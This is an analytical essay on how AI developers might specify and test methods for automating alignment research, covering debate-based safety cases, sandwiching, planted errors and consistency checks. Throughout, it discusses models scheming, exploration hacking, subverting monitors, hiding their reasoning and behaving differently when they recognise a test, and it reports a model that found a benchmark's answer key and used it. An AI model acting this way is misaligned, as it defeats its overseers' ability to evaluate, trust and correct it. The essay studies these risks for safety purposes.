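Later experiments often expose scientists' mistakes, as they did with the aether. This works well in physics, where many hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where testing is harder. Research that makes AI more capable gets especially quick feedback from benchmarks.

Alignment researchers cannot safely run the decisive test, because it would give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues add that a field's reliability can fall as well as rise. At a given moment, most alignment research might be right or most of it might be wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which.

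Developers get some feedback from less dangerous failures. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing. Developers can learn from these cases and try to reproduce them. Supporters of small steps expect such lessons to carry over from each model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues doubt they will do so beyond human level, partly because current models are often easy to catch. These models state their intentions in their written reasoning or take plainly deceptive actions, and a more capable model might do neither.

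Bowkis and colleagues look to scalable oversight and generalisation to make the agents that automate alignment research reliable, and do not conclude that developers should give up on automating it. Both methods still have unsolved problems. A developer that plans to automate alignment research therefore needs one of them, or something better, to justify trusting the agents, and must explain how anyone will know that they have done the work properly.

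### Dickens's objection to bootstrapping

Michael Dickens thinks that relying on AI to solve alignment is a bad plan whatever the details. He says companies that do this are admitting that they cannot solve it themselves. They propose to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a technique nobody has used before, even though failure could kill everyone. He argues that a problem of unknown difficulty is harder than people think, and that an untried technique will work less well than they expect.

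He compares the companies to an imaginary NASA trying to reach the Moon in a world where no one has invented metalworking. It builds its rockets from wood and reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak, but it still does not know what material could survive burning rocket fuel.

Engineers have sometimes succeeded from a fairly unpromising start. When President Kennedy called for a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had sent one person into space, for about 15 minutes, and NASA had not settled how a crew would land on the Moon and return. Dickens's rule would have counted heavily against that programme. But NASA's engineers could watch a rocket fail on a test stand and build another. The objection is strongest where alignment researchers lack that kind of test, which is also where Bowkis and colleagues say the difficulty lies.

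Leike argues that people can check the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher, which answers another part of the objection. But Dickens describes the companies' plan as relying on AI that is already slightly superhuman, in which case people may be unable to judge even the first round of research. A developer should say which level of AI it means, because Leike's argument works only if people can evaluate the AI's output.

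Dickens offers the reply he respects most, which is that a company might believe its plan could well kill everyone but that, if it stopped, a competitor would build superintelligence with even worse methods. He thinks this is mistaken but understandable. To his knowledge, nobody who works directly on building or aligning superintelligence has said it in that role. Even if the reply is right, it justifies gambling because the alternatives are worse, and gives no reason to expect the alignment research to succeed.

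### The dispute over handoff

In November and December 2026, people at AI companies argued publicly about handoff, which means letting AI systems make decisions that humans no longer check. Much of the argument concerned who should govern society. Handoff matters to a safety plan because a developer can hand off the decision about whether its next model is safe long before anyone proposes letting AI run a government.

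In October, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably take over from people as the driving force in society, and urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the responses. Apollo Research warned of the risks of handoff and called on the government to find out quickly how much of the relevant work AI companies had automated. Leike disavowed the supposed consensus.

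Leike's position is consistent with his support for automated alignment research as long as people can check that research. The position becomes harder to maintain once agents take primary responsibility for the work, because human approval of the agents' safety assessment changes little if nobody can tell whether the assessment is right.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also wants people to keep control. According to Mowshowitz, he would use AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems, and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak expects the present course to lead to a quick loss of control. His alternative would need a cap on the pace of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. It would also rely on the monitors' judgement, so people would need a way to tell when the monitors were wrong.

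Amodei responded on 25 November to an Axios report that some people at Anthropic favoured giving AI systems decisions that people now make. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as writing software or designing a cancer drug. He was more cautious about AI that builds its own successors, because its capabilities could grow faster than people could control them or adapt. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), adds that he repeated Anthropic's position that it would be unsafe for Claude to build the next frontier model autonomously without meaningful human oversight and understanding.

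Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but complains that people who reject handover have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

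Amodei's stated condition, meaningful oversight and understanding, would rule out much unchecked reliance on AI if Anthropic defined it in a testable way. Without such a definition, a company could satisfy it by having someone approve research they do not understand. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, so the company already needs to know how well its staff understand Claude's work.

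### When the promise becomes a method

A developer whose plan relies on AI help should name the tasks it will give to AI systems and the ones it will keep for people. A developer could today have an AI agent retrain a model to reduce sycophancy, with success scored on a benchmark the agent has never seen. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to deploy is a very different task, and a plan that calls both "alignment research" hides the difference. If the developer expects to hand that decision to AI systems eventually, it should say so.

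Each task also needs its own check. A program can score a benchmark, and human researchers can repeat a random sample of experiments. Other tasks call for judgement, such as deciding how much a result on a small model reveals about a larger one. For these, the developer has to explain why its chosen method (debate, generalisation from easier tasks or slower expert review) would expose a wrong answer. The developer also needs to check how the evidence fits together. For each safety assessment, it could list the assumptions that several results share, estimate how likely each is to be false, and publish what the overall risk would be if the least certain one were false. In the example of the ten papers, readers would have learned far more from that estimate than from another ten papers.

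The developer must also justify its trust in the first AI researcher. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to keep building frontier AI safely. They concern subversion, which is a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it.

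The last claim is becoming harder to support as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This also makes the other claims less convincing, because a developer can't be sure that a model never attempted subversion if its monitors might have missed the attempt. The developer could start with an older model that is easier to monitor and too weak to carry out subtle sabotage. That model would be a less able researcher, so the developer would have to show that it could still do the work the plan requires.

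Finally, the plan should state which work the developer will stop, and when. Pausing alignment research while training continues would make matters worse. The developer could commit not to train or deploy a successor if reviewers miss too many planted errors in the agents' research, if the safety assessment rests on an argument that no reviewer can follow, or if the estimated risk stays above a stated level after allowing for the chance that a shared assumption is false. It would have to check these conditions often. According to GovAI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from 1% five months earlier, so a developer that reviewed its reliance on AI once a year could miss most of such a change.

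## How specifically a plan must describe its method

A developer may want an AI agent to do AI research inside the company at a level its own staff can no longer judge. It can write "we will use scalable oversight" in its safety plan without having decided very much, because the term could mean debate, iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling. These methods fail in different ways, so a reviewer has almost nothing to check. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, complains in a checklist for such plans that they are often "hopelessly vague", and says they should state who does what, when, how and why.

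### Adding detail to one plan

The developer could start by saying it will train the agent with a named protocol, such as prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system splits a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. A reviewer could then look up the protocol's proof and known weaknesses, such as the correct arguments it rejects, but still wouldn't know what the developer expects debate to achieve.

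The developer therefore adds a claim that no more than one in 1,000 of the agent's steps will be wrong while the company uses it for AI research. The reviewer can now ask whether that error rate is low enough. If the agent takes 50,000 steps a week, up to 50 could be wrong, so the answer depends on how much harm 50 wrong steps could do.

The claim assumes that people are usually right about the small questions that debates end on, that the agent really tries to win during training, and that it behaves the same way in use. Once the developer lists these assumptions, a reviewer can look for any that are missing, or any that the developer's other safety evidence also depends on.

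The developer then gives its evidence for each assumption, which lets the reviewer see where there is none. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment on debate as a training method. When models trained on an AI judge's verdicts in the ordinary way, their accuracy eventually collapsed as they learned to exploit the judge. With debate, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there. That stability matters where nobody knows the right answers, because the developer could not tell when to stop training to avoid a collapse. But the experiment used tasks with known answers, so the developer would have to write "none yet" as its evidence that the benefit carries over to tasks without them.

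If a plan states the resources its method needs, a reviewer can check whether the developer could carry it out. For example, if training needs 100,000 human verdicts and each takes five minutes, the judging will take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person. The developer might instead train a model to imitate the judges, but then the plan must list the accuracy of that imitation as an assumption.

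Finally, the developer names a result that would make it abandon the method, so that a reviewer can hold it to that commitment. For example, it might give up debate for this agent if judges side with the wrong debater in more than 5% of test debates on questions that experts have already settled. Developers tend to leave out such a result. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. But it complained that Anthropic never indicated what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be a sign of dangerous goals, and that Anthropic's argument made too few predictions that a test could prove wrong.

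### Four kinds of safety argument

Engineers in other industries have long written down their claims, assumptions and evidence in safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds.

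In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, as an infant could not steal the diamond. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could cause one if it were unrestricted, but that monitoring and other restrictions prevent it, as a jail would stop the robber. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe, as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security firm.

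Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI systems improve. In *Safety Cases* they also rate how far each argument can scale, and give the top rating only to those that still work when people cannot reliably evaluate a system's output. Inability arguments get the lowest rating, because a system that could do half of the economically valuable thinking in a large country would probably have some dangerous abilities. A narrow system might be an exception, since it could be superhuman at mathematics and still unable to do much harm.

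Control might still be an option, but it depends on testers who try to defeat the restrictions to show what the system could do. A system with superhuman abilities might find an escape that the testers never considered, and its monitors would be checking work that people cannot easily evaluate.

Trustworthiness arguments come in two main forms. In the first, the developer argues that the system is not just pretending to be safe until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. This works only if the system's real tasks are fairly similar to its test tasks, so it cannot by itself justify moving from work people can judge to work they can't. In the second, the developer tries to show from the system's internals that it believes its actions are harmless and that its beliefs are reliable. This could work for a system of any ability, but nobody can yet read a model's beliefs well enough.

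Deferring to an adviser can scale too, but the developer then needs grounds for trusting the adviser. So if a system could cause a catastrophe and people cannot evaluate its work, the developer will probably need a trustworthiness argument about either the system or its adviser, with control as a further defence. An alignment method is supposed to supply that argument.

In the survey *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer says that if each trusted system were used to establish that the next could be trusted, developers who spent a couple of years on careful research might become more than 90%, or even 95%, confident that a superintelligence was safe. He doesn't expect developers to provide high assurance for at least five years. A 10% chance of catastrophe would be a hundred times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

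### A safety case based on debate

The UK's AI Security Institute has shown how much detail a developer could give about a method that does not work yet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and would need a similar safety case.

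The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays below a stated limit, ε, while the company uses the agent.
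4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, the developer must rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to keep from people. One possible test is to continue training one debater while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get robust evidence that a model is not exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, but they admit that this is mostly a hunch and offer no evidence for it.

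The second claim is hard to test directly because nobody has the right answers. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process in which judges assess every possible argument and counterargument. This process is too large to run, but debate is meant to reach the same answers by following a single line of argument. The developer would have to prove that debate does so and show that the imaginary process is usually right. The process could be wrong if judges share a bias, or if a debater uses one term in different senses in different parts of an argument and no judge sees both parts. Small errors in the debaters' probabilities must also not change the answers, and the space for evidence of this is blank too.

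The third claim depends on continuing to train the agent after deployment. Debates assess every action it takes, and the developer retrains it at regular intervals on the results. An agent that planned to behave well only until training ended would never reach that point. This works if little can go wrong between updates. If one decision can do at most ρ worth of damage and the agent makes k decisions before the next update, the damage in that time is at most

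ρ × k

which has to be small compared with everything at stake. If a single decision could be disastrous, retraining would come too late.

For the fourth claim, the developer estimates how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage its research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs five bad ones. If errors occur at random, the chance of five or more is about 0.4% at an error rate of 0.1%, and about 56% at a rate of 0.5%. A scheming agent would not make its errors at random, and could save them for one run or spread a plan over several. The developer therefore resets the data centre after each run. It also has a version of the model, trained as a checker, debate the finished paper several times, and rejects the paper if it fails any of these debates. Buhl and colleagues work through only research sabotage, and leave out the similar arguments needed for malicious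 code and for the agent's escape.

"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" lists five areas for further work: better debate protocols, more experiments, exploration hacking, settings where a few errors could be catastrophic, and how far honest answers lead to aligned actions. It concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. A reviewer could still learn more from this argument than from a confident promise to use debate, because it states its gaps and researchers can work on them. Soon afterwards, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator protocol. Their proof covers part of the sketch's claim that a system that debates well is mostly honest, but under conditions that real training may not meet.

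### Objections to asking for detail

Detail can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests. A plan that listed only the old tests would have been wrong within months, but its readers would have known which tests had failed. Developers can address this by dating each version of a plan and keeping old versions available. Anthropic revised its sabotage report within three weeks, and METR reviewed both versions and explained how its reviews differed.

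Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin during development and last until the developer retires the system. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not simply because they pass their final tests. Keeping a full safety case current would take a lot of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of too much incoming evidence and a lack of shared standards and software for handling it. A short description of the method would be much easier to revise, perhaps once for each new model and whenever an assumption fails.

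Developers may also worry about trade secrets, but they can share these with a reviewer in confidence. Anthropic gave METR its full report, including five passages that it removed from the public version, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought all five removals were reasonable, though it would have published some information from one passage. It wrote that the hidden material had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also all shared non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The public still has to trust the reviewer. METR dropped or softened some of its objections because of private answers from Anthropic that nobody else can check.

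A harder problem is that models learn from what people publish. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models misbehaved less when researchers removed discussion of AI from their training text, and much less when they added examples of AI systems behaving well. If published text can shape a model's behaviour this broadly, a detailed account of a safety test might teach a future model to recognise it. The developer can publish what a test measures and what counts as failure, keep the questions private, and remove descriptions of the test from training data. These precautions may not be enough if a model can work out what a test is for. Debate has the advantage that its rules need not be secret, because the theory already assumes that both debaters know them and play to win.

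The last objection is that detail can make a weak argument look rigorous. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence about uncertain future events, but found that trying to estimate it still improved the safety case. Greenblatt raises a related worry in the survey, that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to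 replace safety cases, not accompany them. Somebody outside the company should try to find flaws in the argument, whatever its format. The developer can help by giving ranges instead of single figures and saying which numbers are guesses.

### A proposed minimum statement

No standard yet specifies how much a developer must write about its alignment method. The following minimum is a proposal. For each kind of work that people will be unable to evaluate, a dated statement should give:

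1. the task, and the level of capability at which the developer expects human evaluation to fail;
2. the method, named precisely enough for an outside researcher to look up or reproduce it;
3. the claim the method supports, with an error rate or range and the setting in which it applies;
4. the assumptions behind the claim, including any that the developer's other safety evidence shares;
5. the evidence for each assumption, or the words "none yet";
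6. the people, computing power and time the method needs, and the model for which it must be ready;
7. the result that would make the developer abandon the method, who decides whether that has happened, and what the developer will then do or stop doing.

A developer could write this description in a few pages and give the details of its tests to a reviewer in confidence. It may name several candidate methods, with a separate entry for each. It may answer "none yet" while the system is still a plan, but once it proposes to build or use the system, it may not give that answer for any assumption the system's safety depends on.

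## Testing a method where no one knows the right answer

A developer that wants to write something better than "none yet" has to test its method, and a test normally compares results with the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can currently test methods reliably only on models weaker than people, because people can then judge whether the method worked. For stronger models, a developer needs a substitute task, where the people using the method don't know the answer but somebody else knows it, knows part of it or will learn it later. Every substitute differs from the real problem in some way, and the difference can make a method look better than it is.

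### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests a method on a model that knows more about a task than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts use the method to try to get reliable answers from the model, without asking experts or reading anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are confident they have succeeded, experts grade the result. The developer then looks at the gap between that result and what the experts would have achieved by supervising the model themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method's effect by this gap, which is smaller the more the method makes up for what the non-experts lack.

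Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They had people chat with an unreliable AI assistant, and used existing answer keys in place of the experts. On hard exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and people using the model got 75%. On questions about a long story that participants had five minutes to consult, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates put experts at 90% or more on both tasks.

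The experiment was easier than real oversight. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Only four people's results counted on each task, because the researchers dropped one person from each group for beating the model unaided. Even at the highest level of confidence, the participants' combined vote on exam questions was right only 81% of the time.

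Later work cast doubt on where the gains came from. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they talked to the model for more than one exchange. Some of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

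Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions so that the model would get 75% right. Participants got 55% right unaided and 71% after questioning the model, so the help seemed to work, but they would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. If a sandwiching study leaves out the model's own score, readers can therefore mistake deference to the model for oversight of it.

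The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested debate in five experiments with 507 people, who chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, they did not do much better than guessing. Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

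Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI judges weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. If a developer tests debate with human judges but trains its model with cheaper AI judges, it has not tested the method it is using.

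Good results from non-experts may not carry over to tasks beyond all experts. When non-experts do well, the method may only be passing on explanations that the model learned from textbooks. No such explanations exist for something that nobody has understood. Sandwiching also needs experts who can grade reliably, so it cannot be used on questions where expert judgement is flawed. A physicist grading a layperson's answers about light in 1880 would have marked belief in the aether as correct.

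A developer can get some warning that a method may fail when no one knows the answer by varying the gap in knowledge between the judges and the experts. It could give the same questions to school leavers, graduates and specialists in a neighbouring field, and measure how much closer the method brings each group's answers to the experts'. If the method helps the specialists a lot and the school leavers hardly at all, it probably depends on the judge already being close to the answer.

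### Answers that arrive later

A developer can ask questions whose answers will soon be known, instead of relying on today's experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends. The model hasn't seen the outcome, so reviewers can use the method to predict it or to judge the model's prediction, then be graded against the published result. *SciPredict* (2026) shows how to build such questions. Specialists chose experiments published after 31 March 2025, wrote down the set-up and the background knowledge a forecaster would need, and asked for the result, taking the correct answer from the paper.

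The tested models must not have seen the answers in training. *BioStudyBench* (2026) therefore uses only biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data. It excluded 95 candidates because earlier versions had appeared as preprints. Using older papers would have meant telling the models to ignore anything they had learned since those papers appeared, and *BioStudyBench* cites evidence that models given this instruction still use later knowledge and recall memorised figures.

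Web search can leak answers too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model on findings published after its training data ended. The model answered 72% of multiple-choice questions correctly without web search, 81% with it, and 70% when the search had a date cutoff. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which questions are safe to use because they don't know when a model's training data ends. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Qwen3 models have no officially documented training cutoff. A developer knows this date for its own models and can tell outside testers.

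A forecasting score means little without something to compare it with. *TasteVal* (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. Always predicting the best score so far would have given an average error of 0.561, so a method shows some insight only if its error is lower than that. When the researchers repeated some experiments with only the random starting point changed, the scores varied enough that even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.211.

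Mathematics allows a cleaner test. Reviewers could use debate to judge an informal argument for an open conjecture, and a machine-checked proof or disproof might later settle the conjecture. But a proof would not show that the original argument was sound, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A judge who accepts every argument will also score well if most of the conjectures turn out to be true. The developer should therefore include arguments for statements that later prove false, and ask judges to identify the faulty step as well as give a verdict.

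Developers most need delayed answers for new models, but little research has come out since those models' cutoffs. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting more questions by using older models, which have more research after their cutoffs. Older models are weaker, though, so the test is less like the real case. Finished research also includes only work that people managed to carry out and interpret, so it may leave out the problems that would defeat them. And if the question is whether a new model would cause harm given the chance, a developer could learn the answer from the harm itself.

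### Planted errors

A developer can plant errors so that it knows the right answers. One team hides flaws in a body of research, and another, which doesn't know where they are, uses the method to look for them. Planting errors can also measure reviewers' ordinary catch rate, but testing the method requires a comparison group that searches without it.

Planting errors that are hard enough to find takes work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. His first errors were too basic and the systems found them easily, so he began deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, which suggests that using several different reviewers helps. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.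 For one, he removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that the researchers might have left out unfavourable results.

Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged things that were not errors. A reviewer could catch every planted error by objecting to every sentence, so the test also needs clean work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI reviewers clean copies of 30 papers, along with copies that each contained a few errors. Most reviewers had false alarm rates below 10%. The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and a different one found 81% in machine learning papers. A reviewer that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine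 learning. A developer should therefore test its method on the kind of research the method will check.

The catch rate depends on which errors the team plants. Suppose a method finds 95% of inserted mistakes and 50% of omissions. If nine in ten planted errors are inserted mistakes, the overall catch rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 91%

If only four in ten real errors are inserted mistakes, the method will catch

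0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68%

Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows the real mixture, as do Zubeldia and colleagues. Litvak considered estimating it from the errors that reviewers find in ordinary papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of a certain kind, for example, each one they find would represent ten. But this doesn't work for kinds of errors that reviewers never catch, because there is no count to scale up.

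The mismatch between planted and real errors is worse in AI research, because the errors that survive training on human approval may be unlike any that a human team would think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an AI agent hide the errors and recording which kinds escape detection. The agent could spread a flaw across a whole collection of papers, for instance by making them all depend on one false assumption. Tests on single papers can't measure whether a method finds such flaws.

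*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty work, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they notice. A poor result is more informative than a good one. If they miss fairly simple flaws, there is little reason to trust them to catch subtle ones, but the developer can't tell from their success on simple flaws how they would do on subtle ones.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

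For some questions, no expert knows the right answer, but several experts can each rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from the answers experts rule out.

Each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them right, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the developer picks one of the K answers at random and asks its specialist whether it is right. If the specialist says yes, the developer knows the right answer. If the specialist says no, the developer has ruled out one answer, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

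Now take only the questions with a ruled-out answer. Let A be the model's accuracy and r the share of these questions on which it picks the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it can't have picked that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out. So

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

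A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out answer 8% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%. Yin and colleagues write the same estimator as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer. With q at 92%, this is 3 × 0.92 − 2, again 76%.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise. With 100 questions, each additional time the model picks a ruled-out choice lowers the estimate by three points. At 76% accuracy, a developer would need about 363 ruled-out answers to match the precision of 100 known correct answers. Yin and colleagues used 300 ruled-out answers from a set of hard exam questions and got estimates averaging 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full answer key. But the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of more than 12 points.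 They found that combining the two kinds of answer usually worked better than using ruled-out answers alone.

Each expert's option must be assigned at random. A model that is 60% accurate on four-option questions should pick a ruled-out answer 13.3% of the time. If experts could choose which option to reject, they would tend to reject silly options that the model also avoids. If that halved the rate to 6.7%, the formula would give an accuracy of 80%. Experts must also be right about their own option. An expert who is fooled by the same wrong answer as the model will confirm it, and the developer will count the model's mistake as a success.

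Yin and colleagues generated the experts' responses from answer keys, so they tested the mathematics but not whether real specialists can give such responses. The method also needs a question with at least three clearly defined answers. If there are only two, as with "Is this model scheming?", an expert who can rule one out already knows the answer, so there is no partial knowledge to use. The method might be better suited to asking which of five training stages caused a model to start falsifying results, if the engineers responsible for each stage could reliably say whether theirs was the cause.

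### Contradictions

Even when no expert can rule out any answer, a developer may know how the answers to different questions should relate. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes checking whether a model's answers violate these relations, in areas such as chess and forecasting. People can't verify a superhuman chess program's judgement of a position, but they know the judgement shouldn't change if the two sides swap places. They also can't verify a forecast for 2030, but they know an event can't be more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030.

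In general, the tester finds a relation P between questions x₁ and x₂ that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers y₁ and y₂:

if P(x₁, x₂) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂) must hold

If two questions are related in a way that limits which pairs of answers can both be right, and the model's answers break that limit, at least one answer is wrong. Counting these violations can give a minimum error rate. Suppose a developer asks each yes-or-no question in two wordings that mean the same thing, and the model contradicts itself on 10% of the questions. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 5% of all the answers are wrong.

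Checking a model's answers for contradictions can establish a minimum number of errors, but not a maximum. A model that calls every system safe never contradicts itself, and neither does one that has thoroughly learned its reviewers' mistakes. If the developer trains the model to be consistent, the check may stop finding errors even though the answers are no more accurate.

Contradictions still help people question a model. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's own answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. But participants as a group did worse than the model alone, so occasionally finding contradictions was not enough.

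### When the model recognises the test

All these tests depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary work. An AI system that helps reviewers find flaws, for example, might report planted flaws when it recognises a test and let real ones through at other times. The developer would then measure a higher catch rate than it gets in practice.

Models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of both and asked them which was which. They scored each model by roughly how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

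That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that they also do so unprompted. Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 once worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. A developer that tests with delayed answers and allows web access has to guard against a model identifying the test and looking for the answers, as well as against ordinary leaks.

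Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, a model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

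Vishwarupe and colleagues show how a modest difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use could reverse a safety claim. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer will accept up to 10% in real use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, the real rate is 25%. More tests of the same kind won't reveal this. Averaging over test-like and ordinary situations won't either, because a model that misbehaves half the time in both has the same average as one that behaves perfectly in tests and always misbehaves in use. The developer has to measure the two separately, for instance by planting flaws in the model's daily work and comparing how often it catches them with how often it catches flaws in formal tests. Even this comparison can fail if the model recognises that the flaws were planted.

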